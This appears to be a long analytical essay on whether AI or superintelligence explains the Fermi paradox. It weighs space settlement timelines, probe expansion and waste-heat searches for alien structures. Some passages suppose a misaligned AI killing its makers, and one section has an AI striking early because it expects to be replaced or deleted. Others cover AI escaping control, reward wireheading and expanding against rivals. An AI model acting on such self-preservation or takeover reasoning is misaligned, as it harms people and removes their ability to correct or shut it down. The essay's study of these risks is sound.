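Humanity is the only civilization whose progress anyone can measure. According to Bailey, forecasters on the website Metaculus predicted in April 2023 that artificial general intelligence, an AI with roughly human abilities in every area, would arrive between 2026 and 2044, with a median of 2032. Superintelligence could follow soon afterwards or take much longer. AI does a growing share of the research at Anthropic, which makes the earlier dates more plausible, but Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to change society slowly, over decades.

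Crewed spaceflight has also progressed, but from a low base. In April 2026, four astronauts spent ten days flying around the Moon and back on Artemis 2. This was the first crewed Moon mission in more than half a century, according to *Artemis 3 has been pushed to late 2027*. NASA announced in October that its next crew would spend 14 days testing equipment in Earth orbit in 2027, and that it aims to land astronauts on the Moon in 2028. It described a first crewed mission to Mars as a later goal and gave no date.

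Much depends on Starship, the large reusable rocket that SpaceX is developing for the Moon and Mars. MacDonald (2026) reports in *SpaceX successfully catches Starship after launch for the first time* that the company first caught a returning Starship upper stage in November 2026. Reusing the whole rocket should make flights cheaper. But Starship uses most of its propellant to reach orbit, so it must refuel there before going further. Thomas reports in *Elon Musk Says Starship Needs Just 6–8 Refueling Launches to Reach Moon* that SpaceX has not yet demonstrated this refuelling and plans to try in early 2027. Elon Musk, who runs the company, expects each Moon landing to need six to eight refuelling flights, whereas a NASA safety adviser estimated about 22.

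Musk had aimed to send an uncrewed ship to Mars by the end of 2026, but SpaceX told investors in February that it would concentrate on the Moon (Reyner, 2026, *SpaceX Puts Mars on Hold, Pivots to Moon Landing by 2027*). Bloomberg Government's *Musk Shifts Focus to Moon as Mars Mission Remains Years Away* (2026) quotes his prediction that a "self-growing city" could take less than ten years on the Moon and more than 20 on Mars. TRT World's *SpaceX prioritises 'self-growing city' on the Moon in less than 10 years* (2026) reports that SpaceX hopes to start building on Mars within five to seven years, although nobody has scheduled a crewed flight.

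Even Musk's timetable puts a Martian city after 2046, later than any date in the Metaculus forecasters' range for human-level AI. The city would also have to grow much larger before it could survive without Earth. If 1,000 people settled on Mars in 2046 and their number doubled every 20 years, they would reach a million in about 2246.

If AI develops quickly, the human case supports Garrett's view that superintelligence arrives before space settlement, and it probably does even if AI takes several more decades. Settlement has a good chance of coming first only if superintelligence is more than a century or two away, or if people deliberately postpone it.

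### How often settlement would come first

One example is weak evidence about 100 million civilizations. Let q be the time a civilization needs to establish a self-sustaining settlement divided by the time it needs to build a superintelligence, both counted from its first interstellar radio. A civilization settles first if its q is less than 1. If humanity, counting from 1960, builds a superintelligence in 2040 and has a self-sustaining settlement in 2246, its q is 286 years divided by 80, or about 3.6.

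Suppose that q follows a bell curve on a scale where halving and doubling count as equal steps. If the median is m, and about two thirds of civilizations have a q within a factor s of it, the share that settle first is

$$P(q<1) = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{\ln m}{\ln s}\right)$$

where Φ(x) is the part of a standard bell curve that lies below x. The table shows how many civilizations out of 100 million would settle first.

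| Median q | Very similar civilizations (s = 1.5) | Moderate variety (s = 2) | Great variety (s = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 340,000 | 5.6 million | 16 million |
| 10 | Fewer than 1 | 45,000 | 1.8 million |
| 30 | Fewer than 1 | About 50 | 98,000 |

If space settlement typically takes about three times as long to achieve as superintelligence, hundreds of thousands of civilizations would still settle space first, even if all civilizations were very similar. For superintelligence to always come first, as in Garrett's order, settlement must take at least ten times as long, and even then civilizations can't vary much.

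Garrett's defenders can reasonably reply that both technologies depend on the same science and industry, so a civilization that is slow at one will probably be slow at the other. That keeps q from varying widely. There may also be a minimum time for learning to live on another planet, which the bell curve ignores. These points make the right-hand column of the table less likely. But they don't show which row humanity is in, and it looks closer to the first row than to the third.

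A civilization that settles other planets first may still not fill the Galaxy. It might lose interest, or it might later build a superintelligence that destroys all its settlements. The 340,000 early settlers are a serious problem for Garrett's argument only if living on several planets protects them.

### Technologies that would also speed up settlement

The development of AI and spaceflight is connected. Garrett noted the irony that AI would probably be a key tool for the breakthroughs that space settlement requires. AI systems could help to design engines, habitats and crops, and robots could prepare a base before anyone arrived. One company is already pursuing both technologies, since SpaceX agreed in early 2026 to buy the AI company xAI.

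Molecular assemblers could help even more. A young colony's greatest weakness is that it can't make most of what it uses, such as medicines, pumps and computer chips. Assemblers that could produce these from local rock and air would let a small colony do without Earth's factories, and might shorten two centuries of growth to a few decades.

How much AI would help a civilization settle space depends on how many years pass between AI that can greatly speed up engineering and AI that escapes control. If AI advances quickly, there may be only a few. Earth and Mars line up for an efficient flight about every 26 months, so five years would offer two or three chances to test anything on Mars. AI might produce decades' worth of designs in that time, but it could not find out whether children grow up healthy in Martian gravity, because children would have to grow up there first.

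If AI stays powerful but controllable for a century, it could help a civilization settle space before superintelligence arrives. Slow progress in AI gives settlers more time to spread and more years to use AI they can still control. Garrett's view therefore depends heavily on a fast takeover, or at least on a short period of safe but powerful AI.

*Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) accepts that the danger is real but focuses on civilizations that survive it. Once a civilization has AI and industry that can run by themselves in space, it is hard to explain why it would not send out at least a few quiet probes or archives. So the filter would have to stop nearly all civilizations before that point.

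### Settling other planets as protection

Garrett recommended that humanity regulate AI quickly and also become a multiplanetary species. If AI destroyed one settlement, the others could survive and learn from its mistakes. People could also test advanced AI at isolated outposts without putting everyone at risk. Schneid (2026) reported in TIME that Musk, too, describes securing the future of civilization as the overriding priority behind his plans for cities in space.

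The case for redundancy is simple when disasters are independent. If each of ten settlements has a 50 percent chance of destroying itself, the chance that all ten do so is about one in a thousand. But some disasters could reach every settlement. If the probability of such a disaster is c, the number of settlements is k, and each would otherwise perish with probability p, the chance of losing them all is

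$$P(\text{all lost}) = c + (1-c)\,p^k$$

With c at 30 percent, a civilization can never reduce the risk below 30 percent, however many planets it settles.

Distance should protect space colonies fairly well from replicators that live on Earth's plants and soil. Mars, for example, has no biosphere for them to eat, and they would have to get there on a spacecraft and then enter a greenhouse. Settlers could inspect or refuse cargo. Replicators designed to live on rock and sunlight would be more dangerous but would grow more slowly. Distance would give similar protection against a nuclear war on Earth, unless someone fired missiles at the colonies.

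A colony on Mars offers much less protection from a superintelligence. A radio message takes about 3 to 22 minutes to reach Mars, so a program could arrive long before a rocket. The colony would also probably run much of the same software as Earth. One reader of Centauri Dreams commented that superintelligent machines would be at a space colony before its human settlers arrived. Machines need no air and can withstand greater acceleration than people can.

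A long head start may not help either. Suppose a colony ship leaves for another star at one percent of the speed of light, and 100 years later a superintelligence sends a probe after it at ten percent. The ship will be one light year away by then, and the probe will catch up in about 11 years. However, the superintelligence would need a reason to chase it. It might see a few thousand people on a distant world as harmless, or as the only possible rivals left.

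Colonies would also depend on Earth for a long time. A settlement that needs spare parts from home would die some years after its suppliers did, so Garrett's argument depends on when a settlement can survive alone. A Moon base in the 2030s would make little difference to that date. A company on Earth would also have little reason to wait for the results of AI tests on outposts while its rivals went ahead.

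The political scientist Daniel Deudney went further in his 2020 book *Dark Skies*, arguing that expansion into space could make humanity's destruction more likely. The technology that can turn an asteroid away from Earth can also direct one towards it. An asteroid one kilometre across, travelling at 20 kilometres a second, would release as much energy as about 75 billion tonnes of TNT, many times more than all existing nuclear weapons combined. Settlements on different planets might also grow apart, distrust one another and go to war.

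Deudney's warning is most convincing for the early period, when most people still live on Earth and a few groups in space can threaten them. It is less convincing as an explanation for why we see no other civilizations, because a war would have to destroy every settlement, which becomes harder as settlements multiply and spread to other stars.

Garrett's remedy, settling other planets, would weaken his explanation if it worked, because civilizations that settled early would escape the filter, and on his own figures there could have been many of them. If settling other planets did not protect them, a superintelligence could stop civilizations even after they had spread, which would make the filter much stronger. But a superintelligence that pursued its makers across space would also have left its home planet, and astronomers might be able to see it.

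## The view that a superintelligence would outlive its makers and be seen

A superintelligence that killed its makers would still exist afterwards, able to spread through space and quite possibly motivated to do so. This is the main objection to AI as the Great Filter. Hanson made it in a passing remark about what might destroy civilizations like ours: "this disaster can't be an unfriendly super-AI, because that should be visible". (Unfriendly is an older word for misaligned.) *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, worked out the implications of this remark.

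Hanson had always counted machine intelligences among the possible colonists. An AI that can defeat a planet's inhabitants must be good at planning, engineering and running its own machines, and settling space takes the same skills. If Omohundro and Bostrom are right that almost any goal gives an AI reasons to acquire resources, it also has a reason to leave its home planet, because nearly all matter and energy lies beyond it. To a distant astronomer, the result might look much like a civilization that had survived and spread into space.

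One commenter on the post wrote that people at the Singularity Institute, which worked on the risk from AI, had always thought that unfriendly AI "exacerbates, and certainly does not explain" the puzzle. It makes the puzzle worse because a civilization's machines may fill the Galaxy even if it loses control of them and its own descendants never spread. If superintelligences ended a billion civilizations and 99 percent of these machines later expanded, astronomers should see 990 million expansions, but they see none.

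### A danger that leaves the sky unexplained

The objection does not show that superintelligence is safe for its makers. The LessWrong post gives the example of a planet that has one chance in a googol (10^100) of producing intelligent life, which then has one chance in ten of surviving its own AI. The sky would be empty because intelligent life almost never evolves, but AI would still destroy nine out of ten civilizations that did evolve.

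The post also points out that each of the two fears makes the other less likely. If nearly every civilization ends by building an AI that expands, very few can have reached our stage, so most of the filter must be early. Expanding AI can't be the usual fate of civilizations at our stage if many have reached it. Katja Grace had earlier reached a similar conclusion using assumptions about how observers should reason from their own existence.

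In *When two existential risks are better than one*, the economist James Miller models this conflict by assuming that humanity faces at most one of two dangers, a late filter or an unfriendly AI. He concludes that convincing evidence for both should possibly make us more optimistic than convincing evidence for only one. If the two dangers can't both be real, the evidence for at least one is misleading, which is a reason to trust the evidence for each less, though not to ignore either danger.

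### How fast a superintelligence could spread

Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, calculated what it would take to send probes to every galaxy a civilization can still reach. They had humanity in mind, but a superintelligence could use the same resources. They assumed that engineers can eventually copy anything nature does, including self-replication and intelligence, and that machines can take over any task.

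Armstrong and Sandberg's plan begins with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury. The panels power machines that dig up the planet and launch the material into orbit, where other machines turn it into mirrors. The mirrors collect more sunlight and send power back to the diggers. They assumed that a third of the sunlight becomes useful power, that a tenth of this power goes into lifting material, that half the material is suitable for mirrors, and that each batch takes five years to process. Under these assumptions, each square kilometre of collector can lift enough material in five years to make more than 600 others. Dismantling Mercury would take about 31 years, with most of the material removed in the last four.

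The mirrors would form a Dyson sphere made of separate pieces. Its power would drive magnetic launchers, so the probes would need rockets only to slow down when they arrived. Each probe would carry a 30-gram replicator. Something that small could be enough, since a one-gram acorn can grow into an oak. The table shows how long the mirrors would have to collect sunlight to launch all the probes.

| Rocket for slowing down | Mass of each probe | Speed, as a share of light speed | Galaxies in reach | Collection time |
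|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear fission | 35 tonnes | 50% | 116 million | 30 minutes |
| Nuclear fusion | 15 tonnes | 80% | 762 million | 6 hours |
| Antimatter | 5 kilograms | 99% | 4.1 billion | 2 hours 20 minutes |

If the replicator weighed 500 tonnes, as in a cautious design that Freitas published in 1980, the launches would take about 900 to 11,400 years, which is still very short compared with the age of the Galaxy.

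Armstrong and Sandberg considered the efficiency of the rockets and the amount of dust between galaxies the weakest parts of their design. At 99 percent of light speed, a grain weighing about a billionth of a gram hits as hard as a grenade. The number of probes that must set out for one to arrive is

$$R = e^{dA\rho}$$

where d is the distance, A is the area of the probe's front and ρ is the number of dangerous grains in each unit of volume. They calculated that R is about 31 for the farthest galaxies and allowed for 40. But because the dust is in the exponent, ten times as much of it would raise R to roughly 700 trillion.

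Dust is a much smaller problem for slower probes, and Bostrom estimates that probes travelling at one percent of light speed could still fill the Milky Way in twenty million years. If no machine could travel between stars, the makers couldn't either, and distance would explain the empty sky whether or not AI was dangerous.

The possibility of travel between galaxies makes a late filter harder to defend. Probes travelling at half the speed of light could have reached us from about 2.6 million galaxies if they had left two billion years ago. At Garrett's rate of one civilization per galaxy per century, those galaxies would already have produced more than a hundred trillion civilizations. A filter would have to stop almost all of them before they launched their first probes. Armstrong and Sandberg accepted that AI and self-replication could be dangerous, but doubted that every civilization would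 destroy itself by misusing them before launching probes, and without visible results. Some might settle their own planetary system before they developed the riskier technologies, and others might launch probes within a few decades of acquiring them.

Whether a superintelligence would want to do any of this is less certain. Several of the motives Armstrong and Sandberg listed depend on a civilization having factions, such as one group that wants to colonize, another that wants to escape, and rulers who send probes ahead to stop both. A single AI might have no such factions, but it would still have reason to spread its copies so that no single accident could destroy them, and to claim resources before a rival did. Naudé (2023), in *Extraterrestrial Artificial Intelligence*, presents the second motive as self-defence, since even a peaceful machine can't be sure that everyone else is peaceful.

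### What searches for waste heat have found

A machine that runs on starlight has to get rid of the energy as heat. Freeman Dyson suggested in 1960 that astronomers look for that heat. The wavelength at which a warm object shines most brightly is roughly

$$\lambda \approx \frac{2900}{T}$$

with λ in thousandths of a millimetre and T in degrees above absolute zero. A structure at room temperature therefore shines mostly at about 10, and one at −140 °C at about 22. NASA's WISE satellite mapped the whole sky at 12 and 22, so astronomers can look for stars that seem ordinary in visible light but too bright at those two wavelengths.

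Project Hephaistos, led by astronomers at Uppsala University, has made the best-known recent search. In the project's second paper, Suazo, Zackrisson and colleagues (2024) searched about five million stars within 1,000 light years and picked out seven candidates, all red dwarfs (small, cool stars). Their excess heat matched what a structure would emit if it captured between 7 and 17 percent of the star's light. Dust from colliding planets could also produce such heat, but astronomers had seen that much dust only around red dwarfs that showed signs of youth, and these seven did not.

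Evidence soon emerged that the candidates might be ordinary red dwarfs with dusty galaxies behind them. Ren, Garrett and Siemion (2024), in *Background Contamination of the Project Hephaistos Dyson Spheres Candidates*, found radio sources close to three of the seven. (Garrett also proposed AI as the filter.) Red dwarfs rarely emit steady radio waves that strong, but distant galaxies often do. WISE's resolution is too low to separate a star from a galaxy directly behind it. *Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates* (2026) cites an estimate that suitable dusty galaxies are common enough for chance alignments to explain all seven.

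The James Webb Space Telescope then settled two of the cases by finding a galaxy about one arcsecond (1/3,600 of a degree) from each star, as Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues (2026) reported in the fourth *Project Hephaistos* paper. A Dyson sphere would have appeared within about a hundredth of an arcsecond of its star, too close for the telescope to tell them apart. At the longest wavelength imaged, one of the stars supplied only about 2 percent of the light. In the third paper, Korn, Suazo and colleagues (2026) examined the seven stars and three similar ones. All ten looked like normal red dwarfs, and Korn and colleagues had no clear explanation for the extra heat of the others. But measurements have since shown that, for most of the original seven, the heat comes from slightly to one side of the star.

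A larger search of 20.8 million stars is under way, and one of its finds is already public. *An unresolved extreme warm infrared excess toward a nearby low-mass star* (Torlakcik, 2026) describes a star about 410 light years away with extra heat equal to about 2 percent of its light. The heat appears in all 16 WISE exposures, and a known neighbouring star can't account for it. Torlakcik considers warm dust plausible and does not claim the source is artificial. A galaxy hidden behind the star could also explain the measurements, as it did for the two Hephaistos stars.

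Other astronomers have looked for galaxies full of such structures. In 2015, the G-HAT programme reported that none of about 100,000 galaxies in the WISE data turned more than 85 percent of its starlight into waste heat. Smaller amounts are harder to rule out because dust in ordinary galaxies also absorbs starlight and warms up.

Five million stars are about one in 50,000 of those in the Galaxy. That is a small sample for finding one civilization that never left home, but a large one for detecting an expanding AI that had encased most of the stars. Even if all eight unresolved Hephaistos candidates had structures around them, that would be fewer than two stars per million. The search could easily have missed structures that capture only a small part of a star's light, or mistaken others for dusty young stars. It is therefore good evidence against machines that use most of the starlight in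 our region, but not against machines that use little.

Some readers of the LessWrong post suggested that we see no expansion because it would arrive almost as soon as its light. A wave of machines crossing the Galaxy at 99.9 percent of light speed would reach the far side only about 100 years after the first light from its launch, so anyone in its path would see an empty sky until shortly before it arrived. But if such waves were common, they would have taken most planets before anyone evolved there, which is the starting point of the grabby aliens model. High speed could explain why we haven't seen the machines, but not why they haven't already arrived, given that others in the Galaxy had a head start of billions of years.

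### What each catastrophe leaves behind

The objection applies with very different force to the four catastrophes that people expect from AI and molecular nanotechnology.

| Catastrophe | What remains | Could it spread into space? | Could intelligence evolve again on the planet? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover by a superintelligence | The AI and the machines it controls | Yes, unless it breaks down or has no reason to leave | Only if the AI leaves the planet habitable and doesn't interfere |
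| War fought with AI | Ruins, weapons that wear out and perhaps survivors | The weapons could not, but the survivors' descendants might | Yes, if complex animals survive |
| Ecophagy | Replicators, and perhaps microbes deep underground | Probably not, unless someone designed the replicators for space | Perhaps, after billions of years |
| Nanotechnological war | Self-copying weapons, and perhaps factories or survivors | Possibly, if weapons or factories already worked in space | Yes if complex animals survive, otherwise as after ecophagy |

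Whether intelligence can return depends largely on how long the planet stays habitable. Earth probably has about a billion years before the brightening Sun makes it too hot for complex life. If a war killed every human but spared other mammals, another intelligent species might evolve within tens of millions of years. If only microbes survived, there probably wouldn't be enough time, since humans appeared more than three billion years after the first microbes. A planet around a smaller star, which brightens much more slowly, could stay habitable long enough for intelligence to evolve several times.

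Ecophagy fits fairly well with the requirement that a filter leave nothing behind, but it fits poorly with the requirement that nearly every civilization face the danger, because industry does not need free-living replicators. Many civilizations may have reasons to build a superintelligence, but it is the most likely of the four to leave something that spreads. Anyone who argues that AI is the filter therefore has to explain why the machines so rarely spread into space.

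### Machines that die with their makers

An AI could kill its makers while it still depended on human industry, for example by designing and releasing a lethal virus. Its computers would then stop when the power failed. Even with a protected power supply, they would fail one by one as their parts wore out, and no machine could make replacements.

That dependence gives an AI a reason to wait, but waiting might also put it at risk. If it expected its makers to replace it next week, even a small chance of surviving on its own could look better than certain deletion. It might also be much better at biology than at judging what an industrial economy needs. It could then be capable of killing everyone even if it were a poor strategist for a superintelligence.

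It is hard to believe that nearly every AI would kill its makers before it could maintain itself. The AI would have to strike after it could kill everyone but before it could run an industry. Robots shorten that period, and a civilization that builds AI has an obvious use for them. If one AI in a thousand waited, a billion civilizations would leave a million AIs that could maintain themselves. The virus would also have to kill every member of the species, because any survivors could rebuild after the machines stopped working.

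### Machines with no reason to leave

Another reply is that the AI survives but has no reason to expand into space. One reader of the LessWrong post gave the example of wireheading, in which an AI takes control of its reward signal and sets it to the maximum. The AI might kill people because they could switch it off, then stay on its home planet with its reward secure. This reply has some merit, because the risk of being switched off is a reason to kill one's makers but not to colonize the Galaxy. It could also apply to many species, if training by reward is a natural way to build an AI on any planet.

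But the reward would stay secure only as long as the machine did. Asteroids, the ageing of its star and other civilizations would all threaten it eventually, so an AI that cared about the distant future would want defences and copies elsewhere. The reply therefore requires nearly every dangerous AI to care only about the present. It also requires the machines to use little energy at home, since one that surrounded its star with power stations might show up in a search for waste heat.

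### War and second chances

A civilization could still destroy itself using AI too weak to survive alone. This possibility avoids the objection, because the weapons would soon stop working. But if anyone survived to rebuild, their descendants would again face the choice between war and settling space.

Suppose that in each round a civilization has a probability q of dying out completely and a probability s of settling space, and that otherwise it collapses and starts again. If these chances stay the same, the probability that it sooner or later settles space is

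$$P = \frac{s}{s+q}$$

If 10 percent of rounds of war and recovery end in extinction and 1 percent in settlement of space, about one civilization in eleven eventually settles space. For fewer than one in a billion to do so, extinction would have to be about a billion times as likely as settlement in every round. Recovery might get harder each time as the easily mined ores and fuels ran out, and a distant observer couldn't distinguish a species that could no longer rebuild from an extinct one. That makes repeated war a stronger explanation than a single war, but the same pattern would have to occur on planets with very different minerals, climates and inhabitants.

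## The view that machine civilizations survive but go unnoticed

Another reply to Hanson is that machines do outlive their makers, but we would not notice them. On this view, a civilization's biological phase is short and ends when its members die out, merge with their machines or hand control to them. The post-biological civilization that follows, made up mainly of machines, lasts for millions of years without showing up in any search. Garrett, who argued in 2024 that AI destroys most civilizations while they still live on one planet, has since developed a version of this view.

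### Garrett's detection window

Between about 1930 and 1990, most of the radio energy that leaked from Earth came from a few powerful transmitters, each broadcasting on a narrow band of frequencies. Most searches for other civilizations still look for narrow-band signals. But people now communicate largely through billions of weak digital devices that spread their signals over wide bands and often aim them in one direction. A distant astronomer looking for the old broadcasts would find fewer every decade, even though humanity still exists.

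Garrett (2025), in *Blink and you'll miss it*, generalized from this example. In 1973 the astronomer Carl Sagan had suggested that a civilization 1,000 years ahead of us might use technology we can't detect and have no interest in talking to us. Garrett replaced Sagan's fixed period with one that depends on how fast technology advances. He assumed that a civilization's technological level, K, grows exponentially:

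$$K(t) = K_0 e^{\alpha t}$$

Here $K_0$ is the level at the start and α is the growth rate per year. We can detect the civilization only while K lies between two limits. Below $K_{\min}$ its signals are too weak, and above $K_{\max}$ it relies on methods that our instruments can't pick up. It reaches the two limits at times

$$t_1 = \frac{1}{\alpha}\ln\frac{K_{\min}}{K_0} \qquad\text{and}\qquad t_2 = \frac{1}{\alpha}\ln\frac{K_{\max}}{K_0}$$

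When we subtract one from the other, $K_0$ cancels, and the civilization is detectable for

$$\tau_d = t_2 - t_1 = \frac{1}{\alpha}\ln\frac{K_{\max}}{K_{\min}}$$

Garrett (2026), in *SETI's blind spot*, assumed that a technology improves about a millionfold between becoming detectable and becoming obsolete. A millionfold improvement is 20 doublings, so this period lasts 20 times as long as one doubling. Garrett gave four cases.

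| Growth | Doubling time | α per year | Detectable for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow, as before industry | 100 years | 0.007 | About 2,000 years |
| Moderate, as in the late 20th century | 25 years | 0.03 | About 500 years |
| Rapid, as in the early years of AI | 5 years | 0.14 | About 100 years |
| Driven by superintelligence | Less than a year | About 0.7 or more | Less than 20 years |

The exact range makes little difference. If technology had to improve by a factor of 10^15 instead of a million, it would need 50 doublings instead of 20, and a civilization whose technology doubled every five years would be detectable for 250 years instead of 100.

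The growth rate matters much more, and it is hard to measure because K has no unit. Garrett took the two slower doubling times from the designer Buckminster Fuller, who estimated that human knowledge doubled about every century until 1900 and every 25 years by 1950. For the five-year figure, Garrett pointed to computing and AI, which have improved faster than most other technologies.

The formula also has a mismatch, because the millionfold range describes one kind of technology, such as powerful radio transmitters, while α is an average over all kinds. The window therefore measures how long one kind of signal lasts, and a civilization that abandons it may start producing another that we can detect. Garrett notes that a sufficiently advanced civilization would be able to detect even Earth's phone masts and radars, which together form a broadband radio source.

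### From dead civilizations to unseen ones

In 2024, Garrett used the Drake equation with L as the time before a civilization destroys itself. In 2025 he put the detection window in its place and kept his other figures, which gives

$$N_{\text{det}} \approx 0.01\,\tau_d$$

If civilizations are detectable for only 100 to 200 years, there would again be one or two detectable civilizations in the Galaxy. We therefore can't tell from radio silence which of Garrett's two explanations is right, even though they describe very different galaxies. If one civilization arose every century and each lasted a billion years, ten million would exist now, of which we could detect one or two. Garrett calls this a "transcendence filter". It hides civilizations without stopping them, so it is not a Great Filter in Hanson's sense.

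This explanation is no more reassuring about AI. Garrett allows that a post-biological civilization might consist of machines that look after their makers or of misaligned machines that killed them, and the formula would be the same in either case. He ends the 2025 paper by asking whether human intelligence will still be around when somebody finds something, or only our machines.

He also points out that searches are more likely to find civilizations that advance slowly. A civilization detectable for 2,000 years is a hundred times as likely to be visible at any given moment as one detectable for 20. If only one civilization in a hundred grew slowly and the rest were driven by superintelligence, about half of those we could see would be slow ones.

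Garrett named several other things that could keep a civilization detectable for longer:

- It might be slow to replace expensive infrastructure, or deliberately stop developing new technology.
- It might build more powerful beacons as its technology improved, if it wanted others to find it.
- It might leave behind beacons or huge structures that lasted long after it had moved on to other technology.

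The result would change even if only a few civilizations left such beacons. If one in ten thousand built a beacon that ran for a million years, the average window would grow by 100 years and the Galaxy would contain one more detectable civilization. Radio telescopes have examined so little of the sky that the lack of detections so far is only weak evidence against such beacons, although Garrett thought we might expect to have found such signals already.

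### Why heat is harder to hide

Garrett recommends looking for waste heat, because all technology must produce it. This is a problem for his own model if energy use grows in step with technology. Humanity uses about 2 × 10^13 watts. After 13 doublings it would use as much power as Earth absorbs from the Sun, and after 44 doublings as much as the Sun produces. A civilization that started at our level and doubled every year would leave Garrett's window after 20 years. After another 24 years, it would need all the light of its star and should be very easy to see.

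A civilization can therefore remain undetectable permanently only if its technology keeps improving while its energy use stays low. This is possible, since a modern phone does far more than a 1960s computer and uses far less power. Garrett mentions that waste heat would limit growth on a planet, but a civilization that could build in space could grow past that limit. He explains why its radio signals might disappear, but we still need a reason why it would not use more energy.

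### Popov's rational machines

The astrophysicist Sergey Popov suggested in a Russian article of May 2026 why advanced civilizations might not settle the Galaxy. As Sergey Ivliev summarizes the argument in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, Popov expects civilizations to become too complicated for their members to govern, so they will delegate more and more large decisions to AI. People dream of settling the Galaxy partly because they find it romantic or want the prestige. A rational adviser would recommend against it because it would cost a great deal and achieve little.

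Popov's argument is plausible for a civilization whose only reason to expand was glory, but much less plausible as a general rule about machines if, as Bostrom argued, a rational machine could have almost any goal. A machine whose goal was to calculate pi would have a practical reason to turn other planets into computers. The argument is strongest for AI that faithfully serves makers with modest needs, and weakest for the misaligned AI that people fear.

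Other authors have drawn different conclusions about machines from the same silence. *Artificial versus Biological Intelligence in the Cosmos* (2020) describes simulations based on the Drake equation, and in most of them artificial intelligence dominates the Milky Way. It suggests that the machines would ignore biological creatures, considering them neither a threat nor a resource. That would explain why the machines haven't contacted us, but not why we see no trace of their activities.

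*The Great Filter hypothesis* (2026) argues that machines probably can't become conscious, because if they could, we would see them colonizing the universe. But a machine doesn't need to be conscious to mine an asteroid and copy itself. If this argument worked, it would also count against the possibility of unconscious machines that can do both.

### Ivliev's quiet probes

Ivliev, an independent researcher in Vienna, accepts that AI might persuade a civilization not to build an empire, but he doesn't think it would stop one from making backups of itself. A civilization that occupies one planetary system could lose everything in a war, an epidemic or an accident with its own AI. Small probes could carry its scientific knowledge, history and the genomes of its living things to other stars, and study the planets there at close range.

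His estimates start with a ten-kilogram probe travelling at one percent of the speed of light. Its energy of motion is

$$E = \tfrac{1}{2}mv^2 = \tfrac{1}{2} \times 10 \times (3 \times 10^6)^2 \approx 4.5 \times 10^{13}\ \text{joules}$$

or 12.5 gigawatt-hours, about as much energy as sunlight delivers to a square kilometre of space near Earth in nine hours. At ten percent of light speed, it would need a hundred times as much. The slower probe would cover 100 light years in 10,000 years.

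About 10,000 planetary systems lie within 100 light years, so a civilization that launched one probe a year could send one to each system in 10,000 years. If each successful probe then built two or three more from local materials, there would be a million to a billion probes within a few million years.

The energy estimate leaves out losses at launch and the means of slowing down, which could weigh far more than the probe itself. But even if each launch took a thousand times as much energy as Ivliev calculated, it would use only about 40 minutes' worth of humanity's present energy consumption.

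Ivliev expresses the choice as a simple inequality. Sending backups is worthwhile if

$$pV > c$$

where p is the chance of a disaster that would destroy everything in one place, V is how much the civilization values its survival and its knowledge, and c is the cost as a share of all its energy. Suppose that we set V at 1, which means that survival is worth as much as everything the civilization has. One of Ivliev's probes a year would cost humanity less than a ten-millionth of its energy. A one-in-a-million chance of needing the backup would be enough to justify it.

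The inequality leaves out the danger that the backups might pose. A superintelligence that wants to keep its goals might worry that a distant copy would change over thousands of years and return as a rival. Sagan and the physicist William Newman warned in 1983 that self-replicating probes could spread through the Galaxy like an infection. Ivliev answers that a careful civilization would limit how often its probes could copy themselves and keep the power to shut them down, but a shutdown order would take a century to reach a probe 100 light years away. A civilization could avoid the problem by sending archives and instruments that cannot think or reproduce, but it would then have to build every probe itself.

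Ivliev guesses that in 50 to 200 years humanity will be able to run self-sustaining industry in space, controlled by AI. He cites SpaceX's plan for up to a million satellites carrying AI computers as a sign that companies are already working on parts of this. He acknowledges that the plan is an ambition and not yet an engineering result.

His estimates suggest that quiet expansion would be easy, but he thinks it more likely that no civilization within reach of the Solar System ever became capable of it than that quiet machines surround us. The first explanation, in his view, does not require every advanced civilization to hide or hold back.

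### Smaller, colder or later

Several researchers have suggested that machines care most about computing and that the best places to compute are hard for us to see. The physics behind some of these proposals is a limit that Rolf Landauer derived in 1961. To erase one bit of information, a computer must give off at least

$$E_{\min} = kT\ln 2$$

joules of heat, where T is the temperature of its surroundings and k is Boltzmann's constant. The colder the surroundings, the more a machine can calculate with the same energy.

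Milan Ćirković and Robert Bradbury applied this to post-biological civilizations in 2006. They expected such civilizations to move towards the cold outer regions of the Galaxy, away from the stars that most searches examine. A computer at 30 degrees above absolute zero could erase ten times as many bits per joule as one at room temperature. It would emit mostly at a wavelength of about 97 micrometres, far longer than the 12 and 22 micrometres that the WISE satellite measured, so WISE could have missed it. But a structure that cold needs 10,000 times the surface area of a room-temperature one to radiate the same heat, and a telescope designed for longer wavelengths could still detect it. In this proposal the machines also travel across the Galaxy, which makes it harder to explain why none of them stopped here.

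In John Smart's 2012 transcension hypothesis, civilizations turn inward instead of spreading into space. Smart argued that they make their computers ever smaller, denser and more efficient until they live in something like a black hole, and so effectively leave the visible universe. Dense computers have an advantage because signals travel less distance between their parts. A message would take a year to cross a mind one light year wide. Ivliev objects that a civilization could do nearly all its thinking at home and still spend a tiny share of its resources on backups elsewhere. He adds that keeping everything in one small place would increase the need for backups.

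In 2017, Anders Sandberg, Stuart Armstrong and Ćirković proposed that civilizations may be dormant while they wait for the universe to cool. They called this the aestivation hypothesis, after the summer sleep of some animals. They calculated that a civilization could do about 10^30 times as much computing with its energy if it saved that energy for the very distant future, when the expanding universe will be much colder. The machines might therefore already be here, or anywhere else, with nearly everything switched off.

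Charles Bennett, Robin Hanson and Jess Riedel replied in 2019 that the calculation assumes a computer can shed its waste only by heating the background of space. Today's universe contains plenty of matter that is not yet in equilibrium, and a computer could use that instead, at a rate that doesn't improve with waiting. If they are right, a civilization would not gain this advantage by sleeping.

A civilization that waits to use the stars' energy also loses some of it, because the stars keep burning. It would therefore have a reason to put them out or dismantle them before waiting, which astronomers might notice.

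### One exception among many

Hanson's point that a few members are enough to spread a species applies to civilizations too, and it is the most serious objection to every explanation in which machines stay at home. If each of n civilizations has a small chance ε of producing machines that expand visibly, the chance that none of them does is

$$P(\text{none}) = (1-\varepsilon)^n \approx e^{-n\varepsilon}$$

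If one in ten million of Garrett's 100 million civilizations were an exception, we should expect ten exceptions, and the chance of having none would be about one in 22,000.

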